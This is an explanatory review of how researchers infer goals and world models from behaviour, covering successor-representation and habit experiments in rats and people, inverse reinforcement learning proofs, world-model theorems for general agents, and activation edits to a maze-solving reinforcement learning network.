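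The results favoured the successor representation. The odds that people switched their opening choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary reward change as after a transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as after the castle's new reward. The transition and castle conditions did not differ reliably. But people switched much more often in both than in the control condition, which the successor representation alone cannot explain. The best-fitting model combined the successor representation with planning. How people build the stored predictions is less clear. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) reports that researchers have mostly assumed one particular learning rule without testing it against others.

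### Rats, people and programs in one maze

These games have only a few steps. de Cothi and colleagues used a much larger space, a ten-by-ten grid of floor sections with a hidden goal. Nine rats ran a real version for chocolate milk, and 18 people walked through a virtual one for money. After the rats and people had trained on the full grid, the researchers removed sections to block the direct route. Each of the 25 layouts had 10 trials of up to 45 seconds, with different starting places.

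They also built three kinds of learner: one that used cached values, one that used a successor representation, and one that planned by searching through possible routes. They made each program follow the path that a rat or person had taken, learning as it went, and at every step they computed the probability the program assigned to the actual next move. The successor representation best fitted 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. Over all the data, the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio against the planner was 538 for people and 225 for rats. Against cached values it was 1,911 for people and 842 for rats.

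Comparing only how often each reached the goal would have given a different impression. The simulated planners reached it more often than the rats and, in the early trials of a layout, more often than the people, yet their choices of route matched the animals' less well. Simulated learners with cached values reached the goal least often. They tended to stay near their old route when a gap blocked it, and often failed when the new route led away from the goal.

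People did show signs of planning. On the first five trials of a layout, their paths were closer to the planner's than to those of the successor representation, and on the last five it was the reverse. The researchers suggest that planning takes effort, so people may fall back on stored predictions once these are good enough. The comparison ranks only three programs, and a mixture might fit better than any of them. All three also define the best route as the shortest, while a rat may prefer a route that feels safe. The planners had to explore each new layout before their searches became useful, so even a planner makes mistakes while its transition model is out of date.

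### How the tests can mislead

A rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation is not necessarily acting from habit. Turner and Balleine point out that calling the behaviour a habit treats the absence of a devaluation effect as evidence of one. The rat may be confused, or something may have impaired its goal-directed control. It may also have developed an aversion to the food's taste but been pressing to relieve its hunger.

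A rat may also know what its action leads to and carry on because it has not yet found out that the sugar now tastes bad. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half got the lithium chloride injection straight after a session with the sugar, and half got it six hours later, too late to cause an aversion. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately made the final action less often than the others, but made the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, the earlier action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar again after the illness.

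Turner and Balleine wanted positive evidence of a habit. They trained 20 rats with two signals, each a combination of sound and light. During one signal only the left lever delivered a sugar pellet, and during the other only the right lever delivered the same kind of pellet. Devaluation then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. In a test without pellets, the rats still pressed the lever that matched the signal, and those with the aversion pressed as much as those without it. When the levers delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less, which confirmed that the aversion was real.

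A planner would also press the matching lever, so that alone is not evidence of a habit. But pressing it just as much after the reward is devalued supports a specific link from signal to press. In a second experiment, one signal led to reward on only half of its appearances late in training. Devaluation then reduced pressing during that signal but not during the reliable one, so the same rats appeared to have both a goal-directed action and a habit.

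Habits have been hard to produce in people in the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues report five attempts to make behaviour more habitual through longer training. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned of a shock to the left or right wrist. One group practised with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal when that wrist's signal appeared. Longer training did not make them more likely to do so, and the other four attempts also failed. Two of those four repeated the only published study that had found the effect in people. The failures suggest that patients who do poorly on such tests may have weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits.

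In the two-step task, a person chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to its own box 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's box the rest of the time, and each box's chance of paying out a coin changes slowly. Suppose someone chooses the left picture, lands in the right picture's box, and finds a coin. A learner with cached values will tend to choose left again, because left was followed by a coin. A planner will switch to right, because right usually leads to the box that just paid. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among 90 people given this task, those who chose more like planners also adjusted their choices more when the researchers made one kind of coin worthless.

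Akam and colleagues cautioned in 2015 that habits can imitate planning in this task. Four links from the last trial's outcome to the next choice are enough. If the left picture's box paid, choose left, and if it didn't, choose right. If the right picture's box paid, choose right, and if it didn't, choose left. Because the payout probabilities change slowly, these choices tend to be good, so ordinary reward could strengthen all four links. A person who followed them would switch and repeat exactly as a planner does, without using the 70 per cent figure. The correlation with devaluation that Gillan and colleagues found is some evidence that their participants were doing more than this, but because it is a correlation across people, it does not show how any one of them chose.

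### Which learner copes with which change

The table below assumes that the learner learns of a change without rerunning the whole route, as in the two-box example, and that its entries do not depend on where the food or the block is. If training had filled separate entries for each position, a lookup table or a set of cached values would adapt at once to any position covered in training. This is how the mouse's table passed every edit to the gap.

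| Learner | What it stores | Reward moved | Outcome devalued | Path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One action for each state | Repeats the old action | Repeats the old action | Repeats the old action |
| Cached values | Expected total reward for each action | Changes only after new runs | Changes only after new runs | Changes only after new runs |
| Successor representation | Expected future visits, and the reward in each state | Changes at once if its old routes led to the new place | Changes at once if its old routes led to a better outcome | Changes only after new runs |
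| Planner | Where each action leads, and the reward in each state | Changes at once | Changes at once | Changes at once |

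## What can be proved about finding goals and world models from behaviour?

Proofs on this subject involve an environment (what each action leads to in each state), a goal and a policy. Two of these can often determine the third. In planning, an agent uses the environment and the goal to find a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer uses the environment and the policy to look for the goal, usually as a reward function that assigns a number to each state. *General agents contain world models* adds the remaining case, in which an observer uses the policy and the goal to work out the environment.

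An edit experiment gives the researcher only part of the mouse's policy, the moves it makes after each edit. She knows how the maze works, but not whether the mouse's network contains that knowledge or what the mouse's goal is. She hopes to infer both from the moves, but a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other. Suppose the cheese is to the right and the mouse moves right. It may want the cheese and know that moving right leads to it. Or it may want to avoid the cheese and wrongly expect moving right to take it left. On open floor, both mice would move the same way.

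### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The theory of inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a generous assumption, that the agent behaves optimally. It picks the actions that bring the most reward in total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, pointed out that infinitely many reward functions may still fit the same policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

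(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and γ discounts later rewards. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a holds them when the agent takes action a everywhere. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state, the total discounted reward an agent collects from there by following the policy. So the condition is that no single change of move would lead to a more valuable state.

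Take a corridor of three squares in which the mouse always moves right and stays at square 3. With γ = 0.9, square 3 is worth 10R₃, because the mouse collects R₃ there forever. Square 2 is worth R₂ + 9R₃, and square 1 is worth R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃. The theorem then comes down to two conditions:

R₂ ≤ R₃ and R₁ ≤ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃

The rewards (0, 0, 1) meet both, so the mouse may care only about square 3. But (0, 0.9, 1) also meets them, and that mouse likes square 2 almost as much as square 3. So does (0.5, 0, 1), for a mouse that prefers square 1 to square 2. Even (0, 0, 0) meets them, because a mouse that cares about nothing does as well by going right as by doing anything else.

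### Changing the maze

Amin and Singh asked how much of this ambiguity an observer could remove by watching the same agent in several environments. Some of it is permanent but harmless, because adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal. No experiment can rule out the all-zero reward either, since it makes any behaviour optimal. The rest comes from having watched too few environments.

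In the corridor, a wall between squares 2 and 3 is enough to distinguish the three non-zero reward functions. With (0, 0.9, 1) the mouse goes to square 2, and with (0.5, 0, 1) it goes to square 1. With (0, 0, 1) it has no preference between squares 1 and 2.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere needs very few environments to find an agent's goal. She first has the agent choose, at each of many states, between staying put and moving to a partner state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. She then offers a choice between getting a middling state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until she finds where the agent's preference flips. She can do this for all the middling states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, each of the three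 searches takes about seven rounds, so about 21 environments are enough.

The task is harder for an experimenter who can only build walls, but using more than one maze still helps. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1, the best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity.

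These results assume that the agent is optimal in every environment, including the new ones, but a mouse with a stimulus-response mapping may not be. In the one-gap maze, for instance, the mouse with the short rule walks away from cheese on its own side of the wall and ends up in column 5. An observer who assumes optimality would conclude that the mouse prefers column 5 to cheese. She would notice her mistake only if the mouse made moves in a later maze that no reward could explain.

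### Separating the goal from the way the agent pursues it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimality. They were thinking of people, who make systematic mistakes, and they treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward function R. The other is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, with all the agent's biases built in:

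p(R) = π

They call p a "planner", but p need not compare any routes, so "decision procedure" is a clearer name here. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some decision procedure produces π from R. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore the reward and return π whatever R is. So even an observer who knows the environment perfectly and can predict every move can't tell what the agent wants unless she assumes something about how it decides.

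They give three pairs that fit any policy at all. Applied to the mouse, they are:

- The decision procedure ignores rewards and always makes the mouse's actual moves, and every reward is 0.
- The procedure takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the move the mouse actually makes and 0 for any other.
- The procedure takes whichever move has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the actual move and 0 for any other.

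The pair with rewards of 1 and 0 is a stimulus-response mapping described in terms of goals. Under it, the mouse "wants" to move down whenever the cheese feature indicates "below". Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't rule out this description, because each new maze only adds entries to the reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help identify the right pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, and the three pairs above need only a few extra lines on top of the policy, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the procedure and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives one of nearly the same length, so simplicity can't determine whether the agent wants something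 or wants to avoid it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages in which a few basic operations are short. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones is presented as a conjecture, based on how intricate human biases are. For a mouse that takes shortest routes, the sensible explanation might be only a few lines long. But the explanation that ignores rewards would then be short too, because the shortest program for the mouse's moves might itself be a search for the shortest route. We could learn from simplicity that the mouse's moves are easy to compute by planning, but not whether its network computes them that way.

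Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about which goals and which kinds of reasoning are plausible. For example, Amin and Singh allow rewards for being in a state but not for making a move, which rules out the possibility that a mouse just likes moving down. A researcher with access to the network can also look at how it computes its moves, but a plain edit only adds one more move to the evidence about the policy.

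### Reading a transition model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* avoids the problem of the unknown goal by giving the agent its goals. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger". The number of subgoals in the sequence is its depth, n. An either-or goal lets the agent satisfy any one of several sequences, and its depth is that of the longest.

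For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

The theorem then gives a way to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, using nothing but the agent's choices. The error of the estimate is at most

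√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The agent must follow a deterministic policy and see the full state. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions, and some way of getting from any state to any other.

Suppose P = 0.5 and the agent always does as well as the best possible agent, so δ = 0. At depth 2 the bound is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is useless because guessing 0.5 for any probability gives an error of at most 0.5. At depth 51 the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Competence at longer sequences can also make up for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives the same bound of 0.1 at depth 501.

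### How either-or choices reveal a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that one square of a maze is icy, and moving right from it succeeds with probability 0.7. Otherwise the mouse stays where it is. A researcher gives the mouse this goal:

*Either move up now, and then succeed at most k times in 10 attempts to move right from the icy square; or move down now, and then succeed more than k times in 10 attempts.*

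The mouse's first move commits it to one of the bets. A mouse that always picks the better bet chooses the one more likely to win, which depends on P. With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent and the chance of more than six is 65 per cent, so the mouse moves down. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it moves up. The researcher tries each value of k in turn, sees the mouse switch at 7, and divides by 10 to estimate P as 0.7.

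The estimate is usually not exact. If P were 0.68 or 0.72, the mouse would also switch at 7, and only more attempts could distinguish the three values. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two steps (reaching the icy square and getting the right outcome) and the opening move adds one. Failures make the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.5, the mouse could switch at 6, 7 or 8 and still meet its guarantee, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

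If moves never fail, as in the invented mouse's mazes, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions there would reveal every wall exactly. The method does worst on rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0 and depth 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still count as competent.

The paper tests the method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 to 0.031 as the agents trained on longer runs of experience and answered deeper questions. It stayed low even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. But these agents were built to learn a transition model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can use bets to extract a model known to be there. It does not test whether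 an agent built without such a model ends up acquiring one.

### Agents with one-step goals

A second theorem in the same paper shows that when all of an agent's goals must be achieved at the next step, the agent can be optimal even though nothing about any transition probability can be inferred from its choices.

If the mouse is asked to be on the square to its right after one move and it moves right, the way may be clear, or there may be a wall, in which case every move would have failed and moving right was as good as any other. The mouse needs to know only which move is best for each target, and a table of best moves is compatible with any probability of success from 0 to 1. An optimal agent for one-move targets could therefore be a pure stimulus-response mapping with no transition model.

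Sequences are more demanding because the agent needs some measure of how often each plan would work. Knowing the best move for each part isn't enough to choose between "fetch the key, then open the door" and "dig through the wall". This is a reason to test agents on multi-stage tasks and to let them choose between such tasks.

Moving the cheese, however, in effect gives the mouse a new goal, "eventually reach that square". This goal has depth 1 even if the walk takes 40 moves, because depth counts subgoals. The bound gives no information at depth 1, and the second theorem covers only goals due at the next step, so neither result applies to the standard edit experiment. The goal also has no deadline. In a maze without loops, a mouse that kept to the left-hand wall would eventually reach every square, so it would score perfectly on every such goal without knowing where anything was. Detours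 come closer to what the theorem requires, because they force the agent through intermediate places, even though nobody names those places as subgoals.

### What the theorem leaves open

*General agents contain world models* states that its theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model exists in the sense that an observer could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. A large enough lookup table with a row for every combination of history and goal would also qualify if it were filled with good choices. The theorem therefore limits how ignorant a general agent can be, but it can't be used to distinguish a planner from a lookup table.

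The proof also applies only to agents that take many goals. It requires the agent to be competent at about n either-or goals for each transition, a small subset of all the goals it could receive. The invented mouse receives none of them, because it has only ever looked for cheese and we can't offer it a bet on ten attempts to cross an icy square.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents could meet the conditions at great depth. They prove that if an imperfect agent's move depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any allowed failure rate below 1, a deep enough goal will make the agent exceed it. The original theorem still holds, since it requires competence only up to some depth. But the guarantee that errors shrink towards zero as depth grows doesn't apply to such agents.

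Their alternative is to check one transition at a time, with goals whose best achievable chance of success depends on that transition alone. For transitions that pass, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this comes to about 0.04. Most of that doesn't shrink as n grows, so longer goals can't fully make up for mistakes. The check uses the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows a particular fact about a known environment, but it wouldn't help anyone explore an unknown one. The check does fit a plausible picture of a trained mouse, which may have accurate information about the corridors it uses and none about the rest of the maze. Rerouting through familiar corridors would then be weak evidence that the mouse knows the others.

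### Agents that gamble or cannot see everything

The invented mouse outputs probabilities for its four moves, so the original theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random among actions, provided that δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent with δ = 0.5 could flip a coin on every bet and still meet its guarantee, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is looser when randomness is allowed. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 51, it is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

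Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. "At most 7 successes in 10 attempts" can be met by 968 sequences of success and failure. His version offers only two sequences, such as "r successes in a row" or "s failures in a row", so the agent only has to compare P to the power r with 1 − P to the power s. For deterministic agents, this also makes the error shrink faster as the depth grows.

The same bound as for random choices holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. Because there is no time limit, moving at random eventually produces the required attempts. The agent only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, and that depends on P. If the goals referred to what the agent sees, an agent in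 a world where everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about that world. An agent trained on what it can see is closer to this second case, so the extension is less reassuring than its title suggests.

### Is it circular to infer a world model from edits?

*General agents contain world models* criticises world-state editing experiments in a footnote. Interpretability researchers often cite an agent's sensible responses to edits as evidence that it has a world model. The paper argues that expecting sensible responses to interventions amounts to assuming that the agent already has a causal world model, so the inference may be circular.

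The charge of circularity would be fair against someone who assumed the responses, but a researcher who runs the experiment observes them. The mouse might have ignored the edit, so using its response as evidence isn't circular.

The reasoning can still be circular if the researcher chooses what to edit by its effect on behaviour. If she tries two hundred directions in the activations and labels the one that sends the mouse to the bottom right corner "the cheese feature", she has discovered nothing when editing that feature sends the mouse there. She can avoid this by finding the feature with a probe, fixing the strength of the edit on one set of mazes, and testing it on another. She also needs some idea of the mouse's goal before she can call a response sensible. In the theorem, the experimenter gives the agents their goals, but in an edit experiment the goal is one of the things the researcher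 is trying to find out.

The footnote's other premise is that consistent behaviour under interventions is as good as having a causal world model. Whether that holds depends on how varied the interventions are. In the one-gap maze, a short rule that never computes where a move leads responds correctly to all 1,500 edits of the gap. So the researcher's inference from correct responses to plain edits fails because she tried too narrow a range of changes, not because she tacitly assumed a transition model, which those responses don't require.

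### Changing what actions do

The footnote draws on a theorem published by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024. According to *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

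Suppose a maze has a lamp and a door, and the lamp always comes on at the moment the door opens. Either the light triggers the lock, or the door presses a switch that turns on the lamp. The transition probabilities can be the same in both cases, so an agent could reach any goal in this maze without knowing which is true. If someone removes the bulb, the door will no longer open in the first case but will work as before in the second. Only an agent that knows whether the lamp controls the door or the door controls the lamp can tell whether its usual route is still available.

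Past behaviour often leaves such questions open. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt assumed that an agent acts on a world model, which is already more than an edit experiment establishes, and derived bounds on what it could do in an environment where nobody has observed it. An observer who has only behavioural records cannot narrow the prediction beyond those bounds.

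*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022), defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A planner meets this criterion almost by definition, while a stimulus-response mapping seems to fail it.

Whether the mouse passes depends on when the change happens. If "up" had moved the mouse down and "down" had moved it up from the start of training, any mouse would have learned the opposite moves, even one with a lookup table. Every mouse would therefore count as an agent if the criterion were applied to training as a whole. The criterion is informative only when applied to the finished network, with learning switched off. The network then needs some way to detect that the moves have changed. The new effects might be visible in its input, as a newly closed wall is, or a researcher might write them into the activations,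 if she can find a feature that records what a move does. The position of the cheese is not such a feature, so a mouse could pass every edit to the cheese without being tested on changed moves.

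## What do edits to situations never met in training rule out?

Plain edits can't distinguish a stable goal from a stimulus-response mapping because the network has already learned a correct response to every situation they produce. A stricter test holds some situations out of training, then edits the network's world state to represent one of them. If the mouse's network had only memorised what to do in each training maze, it would have no stored response for a held-out maze. A planner could work out a route there just as it does elsewhere.

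A researcher could also test this without an edit, by showing the mouse a real maze of the held-out kind. But if the mouse failed, she wouldn't know whether the early layers had missed the cheese in its unfamiliar place or the later layers had failed to find a route to it. An edit writes the cheese's position directly into the activations, so the result depends mainly on the later layers. It can also create states that no real input would produce.

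How much an edit rules out depends heavily on how new the situation is. A mouse may have met every gap position and every cheese position in training, but never a particular combination of the two. It may never have met cheese in a certain part of the maze, as in the experiment of Mini and colleagues. The Othello researchers went furthest and edited in boards that no legal game can reach.

### A table that copies its neighbours

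If the gap in the one-gap maze was never in row 3 during training, then training left out 75 of the starting situations. The researcher can test those 75 by editing the gap feature to row 3 for every combination of mouse square and cheese square.

A bare lookup table has no response to a situation it hasn't stored, but a network always outputs something. A network that had memorised its training situations would probably reuse its response to a similar one, so a fairer comparison is a table that copies its response to the nearest stored situation. Here the nearest situations have the same mouse and cheese squares but a gap in row 2 or row 4, and the table picks between those two at random. This again assumes that the mouse learned to change rows first and then move right.

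| Mouse's row | Correct first move, gap in row 3 | Stored move, gap in row 2 | Stored move, gap in row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down | Down | Down |
| 2 | Down | Right | Down |
| 3 | Right | Up | Down |
| 4 | Up | Up | Right |
| 5 | Up | Up | Up |

Each row of the table covers 15 situations. The copying table is always right when the mouse is in row 1 or row 5, right half the time in rows 2 and 4, and always wrong in row 3. On average it gets 45 of the 75 first moves right, or 60 per cent, without learning anything general, so a score of 60 per cent is no evidence against memorising. The 15 situations with the mouse in row 3 are the ones that matter, because there the correct move differs from every neighbouring answer.

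If the mouse moves right in all 15 cases, it isn't copying neighbouring cases. It might be planning, but the short rule that begins "go to the gap's row" would also pass all 75 tests. Passing therefore rules out memorising, but it does not rule out a compact rule that generalises to the new situations.

We know this rule fails when the cheese is on the mouse's own side of the wall. But nobody has a list of the rules a trained network may have learned, so a researcher can't be sure that her held-out situations would make every one of them fail.

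### Why a failure is hard to interpret

If the mouse instead wanders after the edit, it may have had only a stored mapping, with no response for this case. But the edit may also have produced a combination of activations that the later layers had never received, which could have disrupted a planner as easily as a mapping. When Mini and colleagues added random numbers, similar in size to those in one of their edits, to their network's activations, the mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent.

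Two controls help explain a failure in the edited version of a held-out situation. The researcher can make an equally strong edit that leads to a familiar situation, and she can put the mouse in the real held-out situation. If the mouse passes both controls and fails only the edited version, the edit probably caused the failure. If it passes the familiar edit but fails the held-out situation in both forms, the network probably lacks the ability to handle that situation. The mouse's route also helps, because a mouse that walks efficiently to the wrong place still has working navigation.

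Researchers have misread failures of this kind even without edits. TaxiGPT, a network trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan, made mistakes that led people to conclude its internal map was incoherent. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used edits and other tests of the network's workings to show that it represents intersections and streets, tracks its own position, and steers by what the paper calls a goal compass. The mistakes come from interference between features for different intersections, which share the same activations. This sometimes makes the network lose track of its position, even though its map is otherwise sound.

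According to the same paper, the network groups the features of intersections that have the same legal moves. This can hide such errors, because a network that confuses two of these intersections may still make a legal move and pass a test that scores only the moves.

### A mouse trained with cheese in one corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. At each step it receives an image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Any cheese position outside that block is therefore new to the network, whether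 a researcher moves the cheese there or writes the position into the activations.

About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose positive activations sat where the cheese was. In one of these, channel 55, they set a single activation to +5.5, a strength chosen by trial on one maze. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation.

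To check what the 11 channels carry, the researchers also ran the network on a second maze with different walls, saved those channels' activations, and pasted them in while the network ran on the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, pasting from a maze with its cheese in the same place should change nothing. The researchers measured the mouse's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 11 per cent of mazes when the cheese positions matched and in 40 per cent when they differed.

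We shouldn't expect the 40 per cent to be near 100, because two different cheese positions often lie down the same branch and require the same move. The 11 per cent is harder to explain, and suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

Another measure gave weaker results. Action probabilities changed by an average of 0.88 per cent across every open square in 30 mazes when the cheese location matched, and by 1.26 per cent when it was random. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The researchers suggest that they may have picked channels with a large effect on behaviour in general. They add that an average over all squares can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few important ones.

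### How far the control reached

The average route scores, 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven, are hard to judge on their own. With a probability of 0.647 per move, the mouse would complete a 20-move route without a wrong or wasted move only about once in 6,000 tries. But a mouse that sometimes pauses or turns back may still arrive quite often, which the score does not measure.

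The averages also mix easy targets with hard ones. They cover every open square in 13 by 13 mazes, and up to 25 of the 169 squares lie in the block where training put the cheese, so edits aimed there don't test new target locations. Other squares lie on the way from the bottom left, where the mouse always starts, to the top right, where it tends to go anyway, so they score well with no edit. The real test is the held-out targets that require the mouse to leave this path, and the averages don't show how it did on those.

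Mini and colleagues found that the further a target lay from the path to the top right corner, the lower its score, though the edit still raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network. When they pasted in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed, without running the numbers, that edits would succeed about half the time for the top left corner and about 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right.

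Damage from the edit doesn't explain these failures well, because the mouse still finds its way to a corner. It seems more likely that the mouse's tendency to go where the cheese was during training competes with its tendency to go to the edited position.

The successes rule out a table keyed to the cheese's position, since training put no cheese in most of the maze. But the convolutional layers explain part of this success. They apply the same filters everywhere, so a filter that learns to detect cheese at the top right will also detect it at the bottom left, and if the cheese moves left, the activations in channel 55 move left with it. The network could therefore extend its cheese feature to new squares without any knowledge of the maze. The later layers still had to turn the new position into sensible moves, and they could have done that with a planner or a compact rule.

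### What the mouse's choices depended on

If the mouse were planning to reach the cheese, we would expect how strongly it pursued the cheese to depend on how many steps away the cheese was, because later rewards count for less. Mini and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. They used a logistic regression to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

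The model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The predicted chance of reaching the cheese fell as any of the three distances grew, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, even after controlling for the number of steps. Walls don't affect straight-line distance, so a planner has no reason to use it. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the mouse's pursuit of it.

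The researchers are rightly cautious about this result. In these mazes, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese and the straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers the statistical model's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. The researchers repeated the analysis on 13 networks, the original and 12 others trained with cheese in smaller or larger blocks of the maze. More steps made the network less likely to go to the cheese in all 13. A longer straight-line distance did so in only nine, made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one.

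The cheese's distance from the top right corner had a stronger effect. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. These choices don't fit a single fixed goal, since neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" predicts both. Going to the corner wouldn't have been a good policy in training, since the cheese could be anywhere in a block of 25 squares. Turner, one of the researchers, argued that the network had instead learned several goals, each of which becomes stronger in situations like those where training rewarded it.

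A planner could have several goals, so evidence of several goals doesn't settle how the mouse finds its way. The mazes limit what we can learn about that because they have no loops, so only one path leads from the mouse to any square without doubling back. The network has to pick the correct branch at each fork, which may take a good deal of computation over the walls. But a planner, as defined here, compares routes, and no edit in these mazes requires that. A more informative score would at least separate forks where the correct branch points towards the target from forks where it points away, since simply heading in the target's direction would fail at the second kind.

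### Did the edit change a belief or a motive?

The researchers first described this work in an online post, where they called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected that the channel might simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, which we would expect to change when the cheese moves.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, replied that he used "motivation" as shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a location, which tracks the cheese's position when cheese is present. By this definition, changing where the mouse believes the cheese is is one way to change its motivation. He added that any motive must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motives, so people who look at one channel will wonder where the motive is. His co-author Peli Grietzer gave another reason, which is that several channels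 encode the cheese's position but seem to start computations that favour the cheese under slightly different conditions.

The reader accepted that motives must reduce to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give what he called "scalable control". He thought that if an agent were clever enough and its plans complicated enough, nobody could reliably say which change of belief would make it do a particular kind of thing, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. Editing its values might make it do so. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how learned motives are built than in controlling agents this way.

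The reader seems right about channel 55, which is part of the state representation because it records a position. Turner's definition of "motivation" also covers a stimulus-response mapping, because a learned link from the cheese feature to a move draws the mouse to the cheese too. So even on his definition, changing the "motivation" would not show that the mouse computes where its moves lead.

Another experiment in the same post favours the belief reading. The researchers put the mouse at its starting square, ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference in activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" at every later step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Adding the vector did almost nothing. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place.

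Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector removes the signal that there is cheese at that spot, and that adding it repeats a signal the network already has. In several mazes the mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. In at least one it didn't, so blindness to the cheese isn't the whole explanation.

### Changing which object an agent goes for

To edit only an agent's motive, a researcher would have to change what the agent pursues without changing any fact it represents. A follow-up to the maze work seems at first to have done this. It used Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze, in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers until it played almost perfectly.

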